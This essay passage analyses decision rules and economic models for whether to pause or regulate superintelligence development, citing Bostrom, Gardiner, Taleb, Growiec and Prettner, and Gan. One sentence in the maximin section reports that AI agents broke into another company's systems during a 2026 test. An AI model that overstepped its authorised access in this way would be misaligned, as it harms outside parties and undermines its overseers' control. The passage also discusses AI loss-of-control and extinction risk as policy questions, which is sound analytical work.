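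The right-to-life claim is the stronger half of the argument, because human rights bodies already expect states to protect people from reasonably foreseeable dangers, including those created by private companies. It is difficult, however, to show that extinction by AI is foreseeable in the legal sense. Druzin and colleagues write that experts generally agree that the risk is "non-zero", but almost any conceivable risk is non-zero, and neither the Pfizer court nor the WTO tribunal would have accepted that description as enough. The argument needs positive evidence of danger, such as capability test results or cases in which AI systems have escaped their developers' controls.

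The status of the precautionary principle in international law is also in doubt. In the hormones case, the WTO tribunal declined to decide whether the principle had become a general rule. In 2010, the International Court of Justice ruled on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay about pulp mills that Uruguay had authorised on a shared river. It accepted that a precautionary approach might help to interpret the two countries' treaty, but refused to shift the burden of proof to Uruguay.

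Druzin and colleagues also criticise existing rules for ignoring the threat of extinction. That criticism was fairer before the EU's Code of Practice listed loss of control among the dangers that companies must assess. Even if states have a duty to act, it is only a duty to take reasonable steps. A government could try to meet it in many ways, including a disclosure law like California's, a licensing system or a moratorium.

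## When does an uncertain catastrophe justify forbidding something?

A government that accepts a duty to act on AI still has to choose between a disclosure law, a licence and a halt. Economists normally compare *expected values*. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option and pick the highest total. But nobody has reliable probabilities for a catastrophe that has never happened, so philosophers and economists have proposed rules that do not need them. These rules give different answers about superintelligence, and some have consequences that their supporters did not want.

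### A rule that strikes out every option

The simplest rule, Peterson's, forbids any option with some chance of an outcome worse than a fixed level, such as the death of a billion people.

Suppose building superintelligence carries a one-in-ten chance of such a disaster this century, while doing nothing new carries a one-in-a-thousand chance, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could still happen. Dismantling the AI already in use would leave those dangers in place, so it also carries about a one-in-a-thousand chance. The rule forbids all three options, even though the first is a hundred times more dangerous than the others.

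This is a precise version of the *paralysis objection*, Sunstein's argument that strong precaution forbids every option. In his essay *Precautions & nature*, he calls the principle's strongest forms "incoherent" for this reason. Peterson's rule is narrower than the one Sunstein attacked, since few everyday choices could kill a billion people, but it doesn't help us choose in the cases that matter most.

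Randall replies that the risks of acting and of not acting are rarely equal, so an obvious fix is to compare the risks and ignore the small ones. There are two ways to do this, and *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson, 2018) identifies a problem with each.

A regulator could ignore any catastrophic risk below a threshold, say 1 percent. But if ten laboratories each run a separate risk of 0.5 percent, each passes, while together they create a risk of nearly 5 percent. Stefánsson showed that a planner who uses a threshold can't judge projects one at a time. The planner would have to judge them all at once, which is not feasible.

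Alternatively, a regulator could ignore any *increase* in risk below, say, one percentage point. Suppose a company then releases ten new models, each a little more useful than the last and half a point riskier. The regulator would approve every step but reject the tenth model if it compared it directly with the company's original one, so its preferences are circular. Aviation regulators avoid both problems by capping the total risk and dividing it among the possible failures, but they can measure each failure's share.

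Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, concluded that no version of the principle can reasonably guide decisions that may be fatal. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, extended the proof to cases where people cannot compare every probability or value. One of his theorems assumes only that people should never choose an option that makes catastrophe substantially more likely, and that in at least one case they may. These assumptions contradict each other almost directly, so the theorem is less damaging than Peterson's title suggests. Supporters of precaution can reject every such option, which is easier to defend for human extinction than for a disaster that kills thousands. Otherwise, they have to say how much added risk a benefit can justify.

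### The best worst case

*Maximin* is a milder rule. It compares the worst outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a small table, in which higher numbers are better:

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Alternative 2 | 15 | 5 |

Under maximin, the decision-maker chooses Alternative 1, because its worst outcome is 6 and Alternative 2's is 5. The decision-maker gives up the chance of gaining eight points to avoid losing one. If Scenario 1 had a probability of 99 percent, the expected values would be 6.99 for Alternative 1 and 14.9 for Alternative 2, and choosing Alternative 1 would be absurd.

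The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore argued in 2006 that maximin makes sense only under four conditions:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

Buying insurance is his everyday example. Whether a halt on superintelligence also qualifies is less clear.

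The lack of reliable probabilities is the easiest condition to grant. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, argues that the field "lacks reliable methods to predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models countries deciding whether to race or pause, uses a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and calls the figure empirically grounded. But the figure rests on experts' opinions, and there are no past superintelligences to check those opinions against. Anyone who trusts the figure can use expected value and doesn't need maximin.

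People disagree much more about the gains. Supporters say the world could accept a halt and lose little. The hope in the treaty proposal is for "negligible collateral damage outside of AI". Jonathan Aldred interprets Gardiner's condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them, and many people would count extinction among them. Opponents answer that superintelligence might cure diseases or end poverty, and somebody with a fatal illness may not find the present an acceptable minimum. The condition is easier to meet for a short moratorium than for a permanent ban because a moratorium only delays the gains, though people who die in the meantime would miss them.

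Everyone in this debate agrees that human extinction is unacceptable, but that justifies a halt only if the halt's own worst case is acceptable. A draft treaty in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) would oblige its members to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" to stop superintelligence work in countries that have not joined. If one of those countries had nuclear weapons, such measures could lead to war. A halt that every leading country supports would offer a much stronger guarantee than one that some of them impose on the rest.

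The last condition requires the threat to be credible, not probable. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that building superintelligence would cause catastrophe. One premise is that current techniques can reach superintelligence, because AI improves with more computing power and data. Sceptics can reject that premise, or accept it and still doubt, as Ball does, that anyone has shown how AI would cause extinction. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, which is a precedent for AI overstepping its limits, though not for AI permanently escaping human control. It is still more evidence than physicists ever had that colliders could make dangerous black holes.

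Gardiner's conditions therefore support a halt for someone who finds the threat credible and the present tolerable, and who expects the halt to hold. Someone who lacks any one of these beliefs has no good reason to use maximin here.

### What people would regret

*Minimax regret* also gives weight to missed benefits. The regret of a choice is the gap between its result and the best result available in the same scenario. The rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

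The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson compares the two rules with the example of a lake that is dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would harm land animals that drink the water. Hansson values the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5. There are three scientific opinions about what will happen:

| | The treatment saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
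|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 (regret 0) | −5 (regret 5) | −17 (regret 5) | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 (regret 7) | 0 (regret 0) | −12 (regret 0) | −12 | 7 |

Someone following maximin would leave the lake alone, while someone following minimax regret would treat it. Hansson thinks maximin gives the precautionary answer, since only treatment risks the worst outcome. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it accounts for forgone benefits.

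A decision about superintelligence can have the same structure. The values here are invented, and the third column covers the possibility that a rival country builds it whatever one's own country does:

| | Disaster only if we build it | Superintelligence is safe | A rival causes the disaster anyway | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | −100 | 10 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
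| Halt | 0 | 0 | −101 | −101 | 10 |

The extra point lost in the bottom row represents benefits that the country gave up before the disaster. That one point makes building the maximin choice, which is hardly what anyone wants from a precautionary rule. Gardiner would not apply maximin here, since a halt no longer guarantees an acceptable minimum. Minimax regret favors a halt, but it would favor building if the forgone benefits were worth more than avoiding the disaster. It therefore gives weight to the opponents' complaint without making it automatically decisive. However, it requires people to put numbers on the outcomes, whereas maximin only requires them to rank them.

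Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, give a further reason to prefer minimax regret. They weighted each scenario by how seriously a decision-maker takes it as a possibility, and set three tests for a sensible rule. One test is that if a rule picks the option that would be best in some scenario, taking that scenario more seriously should not make the rule drop that option. Weighted minimax regret always passed all three, while weighted maximin often failed.

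### The argument from ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) give two main arguments for refusing to weigh ruin against benefits.

The first is about repetition. Each risk a civilisation takes may look reasonable by itself, but if each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of destroying it, the civilisation has about a 37 percent chance of surviving 10,000 of them and about a 1 percent chance of surviving 46,000. Taleb and colleagues would therefore treat "any *genuine* risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable".

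The second argument, from Taleb and colleagues, is that extinction is permanent, so its harm counts as infinite. Any probability of extinction above zero then gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. They conclude that whoever proposes an activity must show with near-certainty that it is safe. They apply this argument only to harms that could spread across the world. They would severely restrict genetically modified crops, but regard the harm from nuclear power as comparatively limited and better understood.

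The argument from repetition works only if the risks keep coming and don't shrink fast enough to keep the total low. If the civilisation halves the risk each time, its total risk never exceeds 2 in 10,000. Building superintelligence might be the first of many such risks, or it might be a single dangerous transition.

A worse problem with the argument from infinity is that it brings back the paralysis objection. A one-in-ten chance of an infinite harm and a one-in-a-million chance of it have the same infinite expected loss, so comparing expected losses gives no reason to choose the safer option. Taleb and colleagues answer that some natural risks are practically zero, because the Earth has survived them for over 3 billion years and "otherwise we would not be here". But as Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out about colliders, any observer must be on a planet that survived, so the Earth's survival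 does not by itself show that the risk is low. The answer also leaves out man-made dangers such as nuclear war, which would continue during a halt on AI.

A more modest version of the argument, which doesn't treat the harm as infinite, is still persuasive. People can recover from losing a tenth of everything but not from losing all of it, so total destruction is much more than ten times as bad. That justifies demanding far better evidence of safety when extinction is possible.

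### Keeping a choice open

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that irreversible harm can justify delay even for someone who isn't especially cautious. Their argument applies when people are uncertain about the outcomes, expect to learn more, and have at least one option they could not undo.

Suppose clearing a forest would earn $50 million. The forest also has a one-in-five chance of containing a plant that would make a drug worth $200 million, and clearing it would destroy the plant. Keeping the forest forever is worth $40 million on average, which is less than clearing it now. But if a year's research would settle whether the plant exists, the owner could wait, then keep the forest if it does and clear it if it doesn't. That plan is worth a fifth of 200 plus four-fifths of 50, or $80 million on average, so waiting is better as long as the research and the delay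 cost less than $30 million. Economists call this extra value of a reversible choice its *option value*.

The option-value argument supports a moratorium better than a ban, because someone who never intends to reconsider gains nothing from keeping the option open. It also depends on learning something during the delay. If Ball is right that nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe without building large parts of it, a halt that forbids building those parts has little option value, though one that leaves room for safety research has more.

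Delay can also do irreversible harm. Chisholm and Clarke give the example of greenhouse gases, which stay in the atmosphere for a century or more, so waiting to cut emissions also closes off options. Similarly, people who die during an AI moratorium of a disease that AI would have cured cannot benefit when the moratorium ends. Supporters of a moratorium can reply that governments can repeal a law but may be unable to recall a superintelligence.

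### Matching the remedy to the threat

Sunstein accepts a limited form of precaution. His *anti-catastrophe principle* applies only to potentially catastrophic risks whose probabilities nobody can reliably estimate. For these risks, he thinks regulators should give special attention to the worst case, while still considering the cost of a precaution and any dangers it creates.

The philosopher Daniel Steel turned similar concerns into two tests that together make up what he calls proportionality. The first, *consistency*, requires that a rule not recommend against its own remedy. A rule that governments should stop anything that might conceivably cause extinction fails this test. A halt on AI might conceivably cause extinction by preventing someone from inventing a defence against a pandemic, so the rule would forbid the halt too. Steel advises demanding more evidence, but only enough to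 make the rule consistent. The government might, for example, require a scientifically plausible route to extinction. Supporters of a halt can then argue that superintelligence meets this standard by itself, while a halt would cause extinction only if some other disaster struck that AI would have prevented.

The second test is *efficiency*, which means choosing the least burdensome precaution that a consistent rule recommends. This test is harder for supporters of a halt to meet, because a halt fails if a licence or better safeguards would reduce the risk as much. The treaty proposal argues that milder measures may come too late. Once a company has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control everyone who runs it, as well as everyone who might train another. A model that can do AI research could also find more efficient algorithms, which would weaken any limits on computer chips.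 These are good reasons to act before a dangerous model exists, but they don't by themselves show how far in advance to act.

### Far-fetched threats and pleasant surprises

Critics fear that precaution would lead to policy based on far-fetched threats, since anyone can imagine a way for an invention to end the world. The philosopher David Resnik answers that a threat should count only if there are scientific arguments that it is plausible, based for instance on precedent, analogy or fit with what people already know. The court in the Pfizer case similarly excluded "mere conjecture".

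Steel also examined cases that critics cite as excessive precaution. He found that governments had often not regulated at all. Where they had, the measures were mostly narrow and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on American products containing the sweetener saccharin. This record is reassuring about precaution in general, but a worldwide halt on AI would be a much larger step than requiring a warning label.

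Others object that precaution adds nothing to expected value, because a large enough disaster already counts heavily in the sum. When there are no probabilities, the philosopher Greg Bognar would treat every outcome as equally likely. But the answer then depends on how people divide up the outcomes. If the outcomes are "safe" and "catastrophic", catastrophe has a probability of 50 percent. Splitting "catastrophic" into extinction, permanent dictatorship and loss of control raises that to 75 percent without any new evidence. Hansson uses the term *tuxedo fallacy* for this sort of mistake, in which people treat the world as if its odds were as clear as a casino's.

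Stewart discusses a way to combine expected value with caution. Suppose credible estimates of the risk from superintelligence range from 1 to 20 percent. Building it is worth 10 if it goes well and −100 if it goes badly, while a halt is worth 0. Dismantling all existing AI is worth −5. (These numbers are also invented.) The method has two steps:

1. Discard any option that does not have the highest expected value on at least one estimate. Building is worth 8.9 if the risk is 1 percent and −12 if it is 20 percent, so building and halting are each best on some estimate. Dismantling existing AI never is, so it drops out.
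2. Among the remaining options, choose the one whose lowest expected value is highest. That is 0 for the halt and −12 for building, so the halt wins.

If every estimate had been below about 9 percent, the method would have eliminated the halt at the first step. It therefore rules out extreme remedies that no credible estimate supports. But a single high estimate can decide the result, so the dispute becomes one about whose estimates are credible.

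In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), the philosopher Lara Buchak defends precaution by arguing that people can reasonably give extra weight to worse outcomes even when they know the odds.

A further objection to precaution is that surprises can be pleasant. Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, base their case for precaution on outcomes nobody has thought of. If most surprises are unpleasant, a calculation that uses only known risks will make poorly understood projects look too attractive. A cautious rule can correct this, but it does harm if most surprises are pleasant. In their model, strict precaution beats ordinary calculation only when the project the calculation favours is worth less on average, with all surprises included, than a secure option with no surprises. They accept that the paralysis objection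 may succeed when there is no secure option.

Dominitz and Manski express a similar condition in numbers. Suppose building superintelligence looks 8 points better than a halt across the known possibilities, and the unknown ones have a weight of 0.1. A halt is then the better choice if building would be at least 80 points worse in the unknown cases.

We cannot tell from history whether AI will turn out to be safer or more dangerous than expected. ITIF can cite the good record of most technologies, while the European Environment Agency can cite a century of hazards that people noticed too late. Superintelligence would also differ from anything in either record.

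Grant and Quiggin also found that a strict rule against unpleasant surprises forbids too much. It would even stop a regulator from paying for a study of a project's dangers, because the money would be wasted if the study found a hazard. They prefer a version that allows a risky course if there is a *fallback*, such as a study or pilot project after which the regulator can still say no at a limited cost. In their model, this version does better than the strict rule when an unpleasant surprise has less than a 50% chance of happening.

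Building AI in small, contained steps would fit this version, as long as people could still stop after seeing the results. Ball assumes that they usually can. Tegmark, in his comparison with hydrogen bombs, assumes that with superintelligence they might not be able to.

### Machines that might suffer

A moratorium can also aim to protect AI systems themselves. In 2021, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed that the world stop developing AI that might be conscious while we don't know whether it can suffer. If it can, companies that run many copies could cause suffering on a very large scale. We can avoid this risk by not creating such systems, an option we don't have with animals that already exist.

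The moratorium allows AI that is certainly not conscious and forbids AI whose consciousness is uncertain. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, objects that people also disagree about which systems count as uncertain. Some experts confidently rule out consciousness in today's language models, and others do not. So a regulator who cannot tell whether a model is conscious may also be unable to tell whether the moratorium covers it.

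McClelland's conclusion that this makes the rule untenable seems too strong. Regulators often deal with an uncertain boundary by drawing the line well short of it, as the EPA does with its safety margins for pesticides. The draft treaty on superintelligence takes the same approach. Nobody knows when further progress would produce superintelligence, so the treaty forbids work that would "materially advance" towards it, which means banning some harmless work. A margin for consciousness could ban a great deal of harmless work, because nobody can say how wide it should be. If the rule requires complete certainty, it becomes a zero-risk standard and could forbid almost any AI.

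McClelland instead asks whether an AI has *valenced* states, meaning states that would feel good or bad if the AI were conscious. An AI without them could not suffer even if it were conscious. He compares this with sharks, which lack the cells needed to tell colours apart, so we know they do not experience colour whether or not they are conscious. He would therefore limit the moratorium to AI with valenced states, which he thinks researchers can gradually learn to recognise through ordinary work.

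This boundary is more practical, but it also has problems. A language model might act as if it found something unpleasant only because it has learned from human writing or is playing a role. McClelland also admits that advanced AI might need valenced states, in which case his moratorium would forbid it, but he leaves it to critics to prove that need. Yet he cites researchers who have already reported "functional emotions" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they distinguish from felt emotions. If such states count as valenced, his moratorium would forbid developing more models like those that companies already sell.

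## What is lost by waiting, and how much risk would justify it?

A moratorium delays a technology's benefits along with its dangers. Economists have estimated how much money or how many years of life people lost because of a few past delays.

### What past delays cost

In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects, mostly outside the United States, Congress required drug companies to prove that new drugs worked. They already had to show that the drugs were safe. The economist Sam Peltzman reported in 1973 that companies had introduced about 42 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Using earlier drug sales, he predicted that the number would have stayed near the old level without the law, so he attributed the whole drop to the law. After allowing for the money patients no longer wasted on useless drugs, he estimated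 that the law cost consumers as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on medicines would have.

He probably blamed the law for too much. Henry Grabowski and colleagues found in 1978 that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain, where the rules were looser, so some of the American decline must have had other causes.

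In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, and approvals became faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that patients gained between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life by getting drugs sooner, and lost at most about 56,000 to drugs from the same period that later left the market for safety reasons. This is good evidence that reviews had been too slow, but not evidence against reviewing drugs, because the FDA still checked every one.

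Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million years of life over the previous decade by not approving the rice, assuming it had been available since about 2000. But the first version contained little beta-carotene, and a later one yielded poorly in Philippine field trials, so ordinary plant breeding accounts for part of the delay.

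The third case was a moratorium. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, Japan gradually shut down all its reactors and let them restart only after they met new safety standards. Utilities burned imported fossil fuels instead, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38 percent in the regions that had relied most on nuclear power. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi compared regions with larger and smaller price rises and concluded that people had heated their homes less and that more had died in cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities that held 28 percent of the population. That is about as many as died because of the evacuation around the plant, and far more than the radiation is expected to kill. The estimate leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution, but also the chance that the shutdown prevented a second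 accident.

### What late action cost

The European Environment Agency collected cases of the opposite mistake in *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. In the best-known case, a British factory inspector warned about asbestos dust in 1898, and Britain did not ban the last kinds of asbestos until 1999. The agency cites an estimate that banning asbestos in the Netherlands in 1965, rather than in 1993, would have spared about 34,000 victims and saved €19 billion.

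In the second volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner also examined how often precaution turns out to be a mistake. Of 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms, they judged that only four were. These involved saccharin, irradiated food, a disease of maize, and an American vaccination campaign in 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came. In the other cases, the danger had turned out to be real, scientists still disagreed about it, or governments had never regulated the product.

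We can't use either side's cases to estimate how often precaution does more good than harm, because the agency chose hazards that had already proved harmful and the economists chose delays to products that had mostly proved useful. The 88 alleged false alarms came from critics, but the reviewers who sorted them supported precaution. Their method also could not have detected the kind of loss Peltzman studied, because nobody raises an alarm about a drug that no company develops. The two records do show that mistakes in either direction can lead to thousands of deaths. We therefore need a separate estimate of what would be lost by delaying AI.

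### If only people now alive count

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts from the fact that about 170,000 people die every day. He thinks building superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for a fatal disease than playing Russian roulette. His first model counts only the people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that if superintelligence cured ageing, everyone might face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

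Let x be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. The launch then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to about 33 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would rise again to 67 percent.

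This calculation treats the choice as now or never, but a moratorium offers a third option, which is to launch later, when the risk is lower. Bostrom's second model includes it. While people wait, about 2.5 percent of them die each year, and safety research reduces the risk by some fixed proportion each year. For a risk that starts at 50 percent, his formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best time to wait | Risk at launch |
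|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | None | 50 percent |
| 5 percent | 8.8 years | 32 percent |
| 20 percent | 7.3 years | 10 percent |
| 50 percent | 3.9 years | 3 percent |

In the second row, once the risk is down to 32 percent, another year of research would cut it by about 1.6 percentage points. But 2.5 percent of people would die during that year, and about two-thirds of them would have survived a launch, so the loss from waiting would be about as large as the gain. Long waits are best only when the starting risk is high and research advances at a moderate pace, because very slow progress reduces the risk too little to justify waiting and very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary.

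So even by Bostrom's own method, 97 percent is not a risk that anyone should accept if waiting would lower it reasonably quickly.

### Why he would pause late

The second model assumes that safety research progresses at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it would probably speed up once artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. Until then, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will still work on AGI. Once they have AGI, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it in their research. He expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress and then diminishing returns.

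If that is right, a month's pause adds the most safety just after AGI becomes possible and before anyone deploys it widely. Bostrom's slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many versions of the model, the best pause at that point lasts from a few months to a few years. In some, it is even worth speeding up the earlier work to reach that point sooner.

He also models safety tests, and finds that the developer should launch early if a system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. These tests are crude and usually cannot distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. They still improve the outcome, but only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

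A longer wait would be easier to justify if medicine without AGI were about to slow ageing by 90 percent, because a 50-year delay would then cause fewer deaths than a 10-year delay would today. Giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour a shorter wait, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a risky launch and less time to wait for a safer one.

Bostrom does not claim to have found the right policy. He lists fourteen ways a pause could backfire, including by coming too early and leaving people unwilling to pause again when it would help. A preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* advises readers against "fixating too much on all the specific numbers".

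### People the model leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström says that Bostrom's paper shocked him, partly because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to draw attention to the interests of future generations. Bostrom says openly that he has set those interests aside in the paper. Häggström thinks this is no excuse, because policymakers may act on a half-finished analysis.

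The best wait can be much longer if future people are included. Delay threatens humanity's long-run survival only if something else, such as a nuclear war, destroys civilisation first, however many individuals die of old age in the meantime. Suppose that this background risk is 0.1 percent a year (an invented figure) and that a successful launch would end it. If the risk from AI starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best wait is about 64 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch is about 2 percent instead of 32.

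Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, compared risks in much the same way and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity to take. He also warned that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take larger risks. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that very long delays can be worthwhile when future generations are counted.

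Häggström also objects that the model ignores what people want. He suspects that most ordinary people, if offered a chance to live to 1,000 in exchange for even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030, would think the offer was mad. Neither he nor Bostrom has survey evidence on this. Häggström would want the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched a superintelligence. He concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. A supporter of Bostrom could reply that people who die during a moratorium have not consented to it either.

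Another objection starts from Bostrom's remark that x can also stand for the share of the population that a launch is expected to kill. A plan to kill 97 percent of people, chosen by lot, so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42, so it would pass the model's test. Almost everyone would call the plan monstrous, yet in one respect it is better than a launch with a 97 percent chance of killing everybody, because the survivors could have descendants. The objection also applies to smaller risks, since launching at a 32 percent risk corresponds to killing about a third of humanity to benefit the rest.

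One reply is that killing people deliberately is worse than allowing a risky technology to go ahead, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. Another is that the calculation shows only what raises average life expectancy, not what is acceptable. Both replies are reasonable, but anyone who gives the second accepts the main point, which is that a gain in average life expectancy cannot by itself justify imposing a risk of death on everyone.

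### From 97 percent to 0.28 percent

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner got a very different answer in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026). They imagine a benevolent planner who chooses between two futures. Without AI that can replace all human labour, the economy grows by 1.75 percent a year. With it, the economy grows by 30 percent a year, unless the AI turns out to be misaligned and everyone dies immediately. In their main case, the planner should accept the gamble only if the risk of extinction is below 0.28 percent.

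Their method is closer to Bostrom's than the result suggests. In both models, the highest acceptable risk is

1 − (value of the future without the AI ÷ value of the future if the AI goes well)

Bostrom values a successful future at 35 times the alternative, which gives a break-even risk of failure of 97 percent. Growiec and Prettner value it at only about 0.28 percent more than the alternative.

The reason is that they measure success in consumption, and extra consumption matters less and less as people get richer. Economists describe how quickly it loses value with a number called relative risk aversion. When this number is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, without limit. When it is above 1, well-being approaches a maximum that no amount of wealth can exceed. The acceptable risk depends heavily on this number:

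| Relative risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 45 percent |
| 1.5 (main case) | 0.28 percent |
| 2 | About 0.001 percent |

Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1 because most studies of individual behaviour find them. But these studies cover choices about things like work and savings, and Growiec and Prettner admit that applying them to human extinction is "uncharted territory".

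A second assumption matters almost as much. The planner must assume some level of consumption at which life is no better than death. The published thresholds imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level. In the main case, this puts people at 99.5 percent of the greatest well-being they could ever have, so unlimited wealth could add only another half a percent, which would justify only a tiny risk of death. If today's consumption were only 100 times the zero level, the same formula would give an acceptable risk of about 6 percent, and at 10 times it would give about 20 percent. The 0.28 percent figure therefore depends heavily on this assumption, and reporting it to two decimal places overstates its precision.

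Growiec and Prettner also leave out longer lives, which account for nearly all the benefit in Bostrom's model. They acknowledge that including lower mortality would favour the gamble. In a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, the tolerable risk depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value, and it likewise rises greatly if AI also reduces mortality.

Discounting, which means giving less weight to benefits that come later, explains another part of the gap. Growiec and Prettner discount the future by 3 percent a year, while Bostrom's simplest model uses no discounting. Applying the same 3 percent to his calculation lowers the limit from 97 percent to about 44 percent, because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future.

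Future generations explain little of the difference, even though the planner's calculation has no end date. At a discount rate of 3 percent, an endless future at today's standard of living is worth only about 33 years of it now, which is close to the 40 years that people stand to lose in Bostrom's first model. The two models differ mainly in how much people would gain from success, since the losses from a catastrophe are similar in both.

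Someone who expects AI mainly to make people richer should therefore accept very little risk for it. The case for accepting a large risk depends on AI greatly extending healthy lives, and on other means being unable to do this or doing it only very slowly.

Growiec and Prettner's conclusion about safety research depends less on the level of risk aversion. Even with risk aversion of 1, where wealth is worth a lot of risk, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. An economy growing at 30 percent a year would make up that loss in about seven years, so the sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds. But it suggests that a moderate delay would be well worth it if it removed even a small part of the risk.

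### A limit on risk and a limit on delay

Nobody knows how fast safety research will reduce the risk, so a regulator cannot simply pick the best launch date. It could instead limit the risk directly. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, gives the example of a rule that "companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month". Independent assessors would estimate the risk. Companies with a strong safety case could then move quickly, while others would have to slow down. The group thinks this could be ideal if governments did it well, but warns that such assessments are subjective.

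A limit of 1 percent a month is far from a zero-risk standard. Over a year, it would allow one company to create a risk of about 11 percent. Three companies that each stayed at the limit for two and a half years would together create a risk of about 59 percent.

The regulator may also want to limit the delay, since a rival could catch up in the meantime. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on risk and a limit on delay. Gan models a company that divides its computing power among serving customers, making its AI more capable and researching safety. The hazard, or chance of catastrophe per month, rises as the AI becomes more capable, but safety research reduces the hazard of every later model.

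The example begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at virtually everything. At full speed, that progress takes 18 months. The regulator promises that no stage will arrive more than 12 months late, so the whole period lasts at most 30 months. It also promises to cap the combined risk from three companies at about 5 percent a month, or 1.6 percent each.

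Without any safety research, the last model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it nearly six times. If the company did only safety research, each halving would take about 2.9 months on Gan's central estimate. The total would be about 17 months, which fits within the 30 available. But if research were less than 57 percent as productive as that estimate, 30 months would be too short, and no rule could satisfy both promises.

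Gan then looks for a plan that would work. For the first 12 months, the company puts all its computing power into safety research. It then does the development it would have done at full speed, but a year later. By then it has four times as much computing power, so development needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the company can use the rest for safety. The company keeps both promises under this plan as long as research is at least 69 percent as productive as in the central estimate.

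| Lowest productivity the regulator cannot rule out | Can it guarantee both promises? |
|---|---|
| Below 57 percent of the estimate | No, whatever the rule |
| 57 to 69 percent | Unknown |
| 69 percent | Yes, at a cost of 13 percent of the value of customer services over five years |
| 100 percent | Yes, at a cost of 4.1 percent |

At 69 percent productivity, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed on the central estimate. Customers would bear the entire 13 percent loss at the start, getting nothing for 30 months before normal service resumed. A company that depends on revenue to pay for its computers might not survive that, and Gan's model does not include this risk.

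Better knowledge of how well safety research works would make the promises much easier to keep. If the regulator could rule out the possibility that safety research is less effective than the central estimate, the company could keep both promises with only 7.5 months of pure safety research at the start, then serve customers while it developed stronger models. This plan would still leave a risk of about 8 percent.

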